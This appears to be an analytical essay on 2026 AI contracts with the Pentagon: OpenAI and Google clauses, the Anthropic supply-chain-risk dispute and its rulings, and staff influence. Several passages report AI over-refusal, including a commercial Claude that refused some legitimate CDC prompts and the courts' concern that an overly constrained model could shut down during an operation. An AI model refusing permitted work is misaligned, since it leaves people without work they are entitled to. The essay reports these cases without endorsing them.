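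The Pentagon appears to have asked OpenAI for models that rarely refuse requests. A contract document in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected this language and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final version, then withdrew the statement, and the Pentagon now agrees with OpenAI. Even if it was only a draft, it shows what the Pentagon wanted. The later contract for classified networks has a mission models section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

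Monitoring is hardest on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's models had played a part in the strike on the Iranian girls' school. Anthropic's stricter limits on weapons had not enabled him to see how the military was using Claude.

Human reviewers may also be too slow. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that oversight by government inspectors becomes nearly impossible when small teams with "paper-era methods" have to review systems that work at machine speed. A company's own reviewers would face the same problem if they had to read every exchange between a model and 100,000 soldiers.

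Recruitment affects monitoring too. Anyone who monitors a classified system needs a security clearance and has to be willing to work alongside the military. If the staff who object most strongly to military work avoid these jobs or leave the company, the people best placed to notice a questionable use will be the least likely to object to it.

### What the 2025 contracts required of the companies

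In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office said the awards would draw on the companies' "technology and talent." The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes details of the contracts from over 400 pages of partly redacted documents, which were released through a lawsuit more than a year after the awards.

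Staff expertise was a large part of the deal. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting," comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief it on what their models could do. Their engineers and policy experts would also join tabletop exercises, simulations where participants talk through a crisis. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions. Google also agreed to run seminars on responsible AI and to inform the Pentagon about adversaries' use of AI.

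This is closer cooperation than Google's public statements suggest. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a company spokesperson defended the later classified deal and spoke of "providing API access," meaning a connection through which a customer's software can use a model. The spokesperson listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure as areas of work. These uses are about as peaceful as the ones Google listed in 2018, but the 2026 deal does not limit the Pentagon to them.

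The 2025 contracts also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems." Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the red lines the companies later announced. The phrase "autonomous systems" alone doesn't prove that the companies agreed to work on weapons, because it can also refer to an unarmed submarine or a program that fixes software bugs. But when the companies signed, they hadn't publicly explained which kind they meant.

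In all four contracts, the Pentagon asked the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that this is a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. Her concern is reasonable, but outsiders could learn some things about unreleased models only from the developers, so the Pentagon could ask for both company forecasts and independent assessments.

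### The OpenAI and Google agreements compared

The 2026 agreements moved these models onto classified networks. xAI and OpenAI reached theirs in February, after Anthropic refused an "any lawful purpose" clause, and Google followed in April. OpenAI published the main clauses of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google published none of its clauses, but the technology news site The Information obtained parts of the agreement, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* and other reports quote them.

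| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | The model "will not be used to independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "is not intended for, and should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law | The same "is not intended for" clause |
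| Veto over a lawful use | None in the published clauses | Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions |
| Changes to safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help to change them at the government's request |
| Where the model runs | Only in the cloud | Not public |
| Company staff with clearance | Engineers and safety researchers | Not public |

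Both agreements grant the same broad permission but differ in their exceptions. OpenAI's clause on weapons is worded more firmly ("will not") than Google's ("should not"), but it applies only where existing rules already require human control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's contract cites, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon concludes that a particular weapon meets the directive, OpenAI's clause does not clearly prohibit it.

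OpenAI says that its agreement fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not escape the limits by changing its rules later. The published text supports this for Directive 3000.09, which it cites with the date January 25, 2023. The other references are undated, including one to an executive order that a president could rewrite. A court might still agree with OpenAI, but the published clauses don't settle the question.

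Google's wording on weapons is broader in one respect, because it explicitly includes target selection. It is also badly ambiguous, since "without appropriate human oversight and control" could apply only to autonomous weapons or also to domestic mass surveillance. On the second reading, the wording would allow mass surveillance as long as someone supervised it. The ambiguity may matter little in practice, because experts doubt that "should not be used for" binds the Pentagon at all.

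The most important difference between the two contracts is probably who controls the safety filters. If the Pentagon wanted to do something lawful that OpenAI opposed, OpenAI could decline to change the software that blocks it, while Google would have to help remove the block. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organization LawAI, told Nolan that the government can therefore use Google's model for anything lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract did seem to guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

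Bullock added that the public has seen less of OpenAI's contract than of Google's, so other clauses might undermine these protections. That caution applies especially to the filters, because OpenAI asserts its "full discretion" in its own summary, not in the clauses it quotes. It is also unclear what would happen if a filter blocked something that the contract permits as a lawful purpose, since OpenAI would presumably cite its discretion and the Pentagon would cite the permission.

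Running the model only in the cloud also gives OpenAI some control. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon, and that its agreement rules this out. The argument is good for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data center can still rank targets and send its recommendations to people or weapons elsewhere, so the restriction does little to limit targeting support.

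The February 27 contract obtained by The Intercept confirms that OpenAI will send engineers to work with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. These engineers could spot misuse, but their job is to help the military use the model. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is only weak evidence that those companies lack oversight rights, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

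Much less is known about xAI's terms. The company, now part of SpaceX, accepted the "any lawful purpose" standard but has not published any clauses to compare with OpenAI's or Google's. On May 1, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: the three labs, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Democratic senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released almost no contractual details. She requested the full texts and asked whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic.

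### OpenAI's revision

On March 2, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced revised terms that bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

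Employees probably had some influence on the revision. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that Sam Altman first announced it in a memo to staff, which he then posted publicly. According to The Decoder, Noam Brown, a well-known OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left too many questions open and backed the new terms. But customers were angry too. EFF, a digital rights group, cites early reports that people were deleting the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the earlier rate. Altman therefore had reason to act even if his staff had been content, and it is unclear how much of the change was due to them.

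The clause on purchased data was an improvement, because the original text did not mention such data. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" offer less protection, because American agencies often pick up Americans' messages while spying on foreigners, which they call incidental collection, and can say that they did not intend to monitor those Americans. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the qualification was a "get out of jail free card." EFF likewise argues that the government does not understand "consistent with applicable laws" to rule out domestic surveillance.

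An OpenAI spokesperson rejected this reading. In comments reproduced by TechYes, she said the agreement does not let the Pentagon collect or analyze Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way." If the contract contained that exact wording, it would set a much clearer limit than the published clauses do.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies is also hard to interpret. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that it was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's models away from analysts who were urgently needed in the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral judge. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's head of national security partnerships had told Brown that the contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of American law that governs most covert intelligence gathering. But the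 Defense Intelligence Agency does some work under Title 50 and some in direct support of military operations. Its analysts could use OpenAI's models for some tasks if the exclusion depends on the type of work, but for none if it depends on the agency.

The public cannot check the final wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the new language on March 3, before the two sides had signed it, and the classified-network contract that The Intercept obtained predates the revision. In July, Warren was still asking the Pentagon whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

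### Is "lawful" a good enough limit?

OpenAI's best argument for the lawful-use standard is that a company has a duty to an elected government. OpenAI writes in its principles that accountable institutions, not "a small group of private actors," should decide how governments use AI. A company that puts its own judgment first might also refuse something that most voters badly need.

Some critics of military AI share this worry about private power. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies should not make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations," including which guardrails constrain an army. She wants stricter limits than the Pentagon does, but she doesn't want OpenAI to set them.

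The critics, including Amodei, mainly reply that American law has not caught up with what AI can do. Purchased personal data is the clearest example. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of a phone's past movements from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it buys from brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can lawfully feed such data into an AI system, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

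Before modern AI, people had some protection because agencies collected more data than they could analyze. An agency might have location data from millions of phones but only enough analysts to study a handful of the owners. With an AI model, the agency can study all of them. This is much more intrusive, but the law hasn't changed, so a contract that permits every lawful use also permits this analysis unless it contains an exception like OpenAI's.

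The law on autonomous weapons is even more permissive. Warren notes that no American law prohibits the Pentagon from using them in war. The main restriction is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which it can rewrite. The directive, OpenAI's principles and Google's contract all use the word "appropriate" to describe the human role. In practice, the military will usually decide what is appropriate, because it knows what the weapon is doing and the companies often don't.

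The word "lawful" has the same problem. Government lawyers judge whether a secret operation is legal, and the people it harms may never learn enough to challenge it in court. An engineer who trusts those lawyers can reasonably accept the standard, but Alex Turner did not trust them.

The democratic argument also depends on elected representatives knowing what the government has bought. Two months after the Pentagon announced the eight agreements, Warren was asking for their texts, and the versions that The Intercept won in court are heavily blacked out. Some secrecy about military operations is necessary, but it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing whether Google may refuse to change a filter.

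Both sides could agree that legislation would be better than company rules. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and the company's management deleted it without needing anyone's permission. The two sides disagree about what a company should do before Congress acts. Those who favor the lawful-use standard think a supplier should argue for new laws and follow existing ones in the meantime, as OpenAI says it does. Critics of the standard see no reason for a company to help with something harmful just because lawmakers have been slow to forbid it. The critics seem right about purchased data, where Congress failed to foresee AI analysis of the whole population rather than authorizing it. Their case is weaker where lawmakers have considered a practice and decided to allow it.

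Congress had made little progress on military AI by late April 2026, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), though campaigners hoped to add safeguards to the annual defense policy bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule", which would give the human operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think before approving an attack. Five seconds is very little time to judge whether a building is a school, but a law of this kind would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching companies.

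## The Anthropic dispute and the power of government

A company that wants stricter limits than the law provides can refuse to sign an agreement. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and the Trump administration tried to cut it off from the Pentagon, every other federal agency and all of the Pentagon's contractors. One federal court has since ruled those penalties unlawful, but another has upheld a parallel penalty, so the Pentagon still treats Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

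### From trusted supplier to deadline

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Most of this history comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

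Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and the monitoring software on the government version of Claude only recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read.

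In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft wording by email from December until early March. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract, making it harder to grant Anthropic an exception.

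The American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 added to the mistrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says Anthropic submitted to the court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the raid. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running.

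Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders. The threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

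Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He signed the formal decision on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. In an email to Amodei that morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" about the latest draft of the contract.

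### How far the penalties reached

Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. Hegseth threatened a much larger loss when he posted that every company that does business with the military must stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. A shipyard that repairs Navy vessels, for example, could not have used Claude even to answer emails from its civilian customers.

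The formal letter was narrower than the post. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the shipyard could keep Claude for everything else. But many customers had read the post and probably not the statute. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

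Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." The company had good reason to make the harm look large. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended the penalties by then.

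Hegseth based the designation on two laws, so two courts judged it. The first law, section 3252 of the military code, grew out of a 2010 act, and Anthropic challenged the designation under it before Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. As of September, it was the only American company to have received the section 3252 designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

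### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's central argument is that military decisions belong to an elected government. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Michael objected to terms that would bind the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law." His complaint was that a supplier would decide, so he did not need to show that the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans or build fully autonomous weapons.

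This argument is more pressing in emergencies. Michael said that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If a swarm of drones were approaching a base and only an autonomous system could react quickly enough, a commander who had to call Anthropic first could lose the base. Anthropic may have meant the exception as a concession, but Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions.

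The Pentagon also worried that the model might fail when troops needed it. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The military uses a different version, and nothing suggests that Anthropic caused the refusals on purpose. But the refusals show that a company's safety training can get in the way of legitimate government work.

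Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, defended the designation after Lin struck it down. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects when a company keeps control over lawful uses of its technology while the military depends on it as a supplier.

This is a good case for buying from someone else. It is a much weaker case for cutting Anthropic off from companies that use Claude for civilian work, since using Claude for the shipyard's emails poses no risk to a commander. The emergency example is also weaker than it looks, because the bans existed only in the contract. A commander could have used Claude against the drones and dealt with the legal dispute afterwards. The Pentagon can fairly reply that it shouldn't have to plan on breaking its contracts.

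### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. For the weapons ban, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough. Language models can misjudge a situation or depart from their instructions, and without a human to catch the error, the wrong people may die. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not on any wish to second-guess the Pentagon on military operations.

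This objection would no longer apply if a later model were reliable enough. The Pentagon could claim to be the better judge of that, since it tests each model before using it. But the developer knows things about a model's training that the Pentagon does not, and other manufacturers also tell customers when a product is unsafe for a particular use.

On surveillance, Amodei told Michael that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways lawmakers had not anticipated. He added that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. The second point is technical, but the first is a political judgment about what the law should forbid, and an AI company has no special authority on that. Anthropic's best ground for this ban is that a business does not have to sell its product for a purpose it thinks is wrong.

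Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On March 5, with the war against Iran under way, Amodei promised to provide the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the move took. The offer makes it hard to accept Hegseth's charge that Anthropic was holding troops "hostage," though the troops would still have lost a model they valued after the transition.

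Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on more than their public statements suggest. Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business, and Lin thought it undisputed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. The two sides went to court over what else the government may do to a company that refuses its terms.

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

On March 26, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She made explicit that her injunction neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor prevented it from switching to competitors (Lin, 2026). On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had broken the law by punishing protected speech, giving no notice and misusing the statute.

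The speech claim depended on the government's motive. Under the First Amendment, the government may not punish someone for criticizing it. A plaintiff has to show that it spoke on a protected subject, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

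Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael wrote in his four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin was not persuaded, because the same two bans had been in force for two years while the Pentagon granted the company clearances and praised its work, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

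She also relied on the explanation from the government's lawyers that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever its contract said. If that was the real concern, she reasoned, signing on February 27 would not have spared Anthropic the penalties, so its refusal to sign could not have caused them.

This part of the ruling is open to challenge. Hegseth set out the penalties on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and offered to drop them if Anthropic signed, which suggests that the refusal did matter. Anthropic's views had already been in the press for weeks, so the threat may still have been a response to them. But a saboteur could also have signed, so the more the government relies on that offer, the harder it is to believe that it feared sabotage.

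Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to speech when the government acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this rule did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond what a customer does. A customer can stop buying from a company, but it cannot normally forbid its other suppliers from doing business with that company. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that rule.

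The second violation was the lack of warning. The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before branding it a danger and taking away its right to compete for federal work, unless there is an emergency. A conversation could have corrected a basic mistake here. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, but Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies that run it test it first.

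In court, the government dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that a new version might contain hidden changes. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin attributed mainly to the company's criticism.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must also conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered, and the department admitted to procedural errors. The section does not allow the secretary to order a general boycott.

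Lin also pointed to the government's private behavior. Just after the designation, Michael had told Anthropic that a deal was close. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. She thought officials would hardly do either if they believed Anthropic might sabotage its software.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

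Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. On September 25, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

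The main reason was that the 2018 law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the person needs no bad motive, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble.

Anthropic again argued that it had no hidden way into models already in use. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. He also warned of the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

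| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply chain act |
| Whom it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
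| Notice | The government had to give it first | The government could give it afterwards |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But their conclusions about why Hegseth acted conflict. If he wanted to punish criticism, his choice of statute should not make the action lawful.

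In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the 2018 law as well. The law lists "manipulate" with verbs such as "sabotage," so she took it to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

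Henderson's reading seems better because the majority's has no obvious limit. Every AI company shapes its models' behavior through training, and every safety filter denies some users a function. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters under its Pentagon agreement. On the majority's reading, a future secretary in a dispute with OpenAI could call that a supply chain risk. The majority can answer that the law leaves such judgments to the secretary, who needs evidence, and that this case involved an unresolved dispute over a term the Pentagon considered essential.

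### Where the dispute stands

On September 3, between the two rulings, Michael announced that "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The statement could be literally true because Lin's order a week earlier did not affect the designation under the 2018 law, even though the announcement looked like defiance of that order.

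The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban, so contractors may use Claude in the rest of their business and civilian agencies may buy it.

Both rulings could still be overturned. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive, but that is weak evidence without knowing how many similar requests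 it turned down. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was still pending in October.

The government's relations with Anthropic outside the courtroom are just as divided. After the September ruling, Hegseth posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Yet news outlets reported in the spring that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos. As late as August, Lin found that the government was still discussing sensitive work with Anthropic.

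### What the public thinks

Americans seem to sympathize with parts of Anthropic's position, but polls cannot determine who should have won the dispute. In the February poll that ITIF published, most respondents said technology companies should be allowed to set limits on AI. The large majority who wanted a human to approve any use of lethal force held a stricter position than Anthropic, which objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because the models were not ready.

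A differently worded question gave a different impression. When Jungherr and colleagues asked Americans in January about a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, average support was at or above the midpoint of the scale. People may dislike the idea of a machine deciding to kill but feel differently about one that defends them, and the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" could describe either.

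Both surveys came before the designation in March. Someone can believe that Anthropic was entitled to set limits and that the Pentagon was entitled to drop the company, so neither result shows what people think of the penalty. A useful survey question would describe Anthropic's refusal and offer several possible government responses, from ending the contract to barring contractors from all business with the company.

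### Leaders or staff?

Anthropic's refusal is the clearest case since Project Maven of a major AI company turning down military terms, but its staff had much less visible influence than Google's did in 2018. Amodei handled the negotiations himself, and the company's head of policy, Sarah Heck, joined him at the February meeting. Lin's account of the facts mentions no petition, resignation or other pressure from employees.

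Anthropic's military terms also included the bans from the beginning, so no protest was needed. The company told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders started the company. At Google, by contrast, management wanted the Maven contract and employees objected.

Staff may still have made it harder for Amodei to give way. People who join a company known for its concern about AI safety probably care more about such limits than the average engineer does, and a chief executive who abandoned the limits could expect some of them to leave. If leaders foresee this, they may hold firm even if no one signs a letter. But a leader who sincerely believes in the limits would act the same way, so the public evidence cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Internal messages about how staff might react, or a similar dispute in which Anthropic's leaders wanted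 to give way and employees did not, would be more informative.

On February 27, Amodei wrote a post to employees that called OpenAI's safety arrangements with the Pentagon "safety theater" and accused both of lying. The Information published the leaked post on March 4. The next day, Amodei apologized for its tone and said that Anthropic had not leaked it. The government's lawyers later cited the post as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although Lin noted that it became public only after Hegseth had signed the designation.

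In the post, the chief executive explains a decision to his staff rather than responding to pressure from them. The company's position is therefore better evidence of the influence founders have when they keep control than of the influence employees have. An engineer who wants to limit military use might have more effect by helping to start a company, or by joining one whose leaders already agree, than by petitioning leaders who don't.

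### What other companies could learn

The dispute put a rough price on refusal. In the comparison of costs that a company makes when its staff protest, the penalty for refusing, P, had once been close to zero. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, Anthropic's estimated loss for 2026 was ten times the most its contract could have brought in over two years. A rival that saw only a one-in-ten chance of the same treatment would face an expected loss of $200 million, as much as the whole contract. (These are revenues, and the loss in profit would be smaller.)

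Lin's rulings reduced the penalty for refusing the government's demands by lifting the boycott, but the D.C. Circuit left the threat in place. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also warned of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, a company may be penalized before it gets a hearing and may have lost its customers by then.

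It is harder to show that the penalty changed what any company did. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before the designation, and OpenAI signed within hours of it, after negotiations that must have begun earlier. Hegseth had told Amodei on February 24 that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Google signed in April, when the danger of refusing was clear, but it had been rebuilding its military business for years and might have signed anyway. The penalty could have deterred mainly undecided companies from refusing, and there may have been few of them.

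OpenAI kept some contract language on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon did not penalize it. The Pentagon evidently tolerated limits that it could describe as existing law or that it accepted in negotiation, but it punished a supplier for publicly insisting on limits of its own. A company that wants restrictions may conclude that it should ask for them quietly and present them as a restatement of the law. Such restrictions would be easier to win but less likely to constrain anyone.

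Another possible lesson is that AI companies should stay out of military work. The D.C. Circuit worried about the "continued integration" of Claude into systems the military already relied on, and even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. A company that has never sold to the Pentagon has no contract to lose and no executive whose questions about a raid could count against it. This is a reason to prefer the complete refusal that Google's employees asked for in April to Anthropic's policy of supplying most things and withholding two. But complete refusal might not be safe either, since Hegseth also threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. He never carried out that threat, so no court has decided whether the law can force a company to provide an AI model on terms it has rejected.

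Anthropic's survival suggests the opposite. It kept its two bans and won a court order against the worst of the penalties, and within seven weeks of the designation the White House wanted to discuss its new model. But Anthropic could afford the lawsuits, and had a large civilian business and a product that officials found hard to ignore. A start-up that depends on the Pentagon for most of its revenue has none of these advantages, and might run out of money before a court considered its case.

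## What staff resistance changes in defense AI

Anthropic kept its two bans, but the Pentagon replaced Claude with competitors' models. A refusal keeps a technology from the armed forces only if nobody else will supply something about as good. Its effect therefore depends on how many other companies are capable of supplying the technology and whether the refusal makes them more or less likely to refuse too.

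### How many suppliers have to refuse

Suppose n companies could supply a model for some military use, and each refuses with probability q. If they decide independently, the chance that all refuse is q^n. When q is 0.5, this is about 6 percent with four suppliers and 0.4 percent with eight. If a protest at one of the four companies makes that company certain to refuse, the chance that all four refuse rises only from about 6 to 12.5 percent.

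But companies don't decide independently. Staff at the main labs know one another and move between employers, so a norm against some use could spread to all the labs. Say there is an even chance of this. If it happens, each company refuses with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. Each company still refuses half the time, but they now tend to refuse together.

Fear of losing contracts has the opposite effect. Suppose the first company has a 50% chance of refusing and, if it does, the government punishes it so severely that each of the others then has only a 10% chance of refusing.

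| Chance that every supplier refuses | 1 supplier | 4 suppliers | 8 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| A norm that may spread to all of them | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Punishment for the first to refuse | 50% | 0.05% | Almost zero |

The probabilities are invented, but the differences between the rows are large enough to matter. Staff who want to block a use altogether should organize across companies, as Google and OpenAI employees tried to do with their joint letter in February 2026. A government that wants the technology should settle with the first company that resists, or make an example of it. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports an official's view that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said in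 March that he wanted every lab on "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy, according to Fortune (2026).

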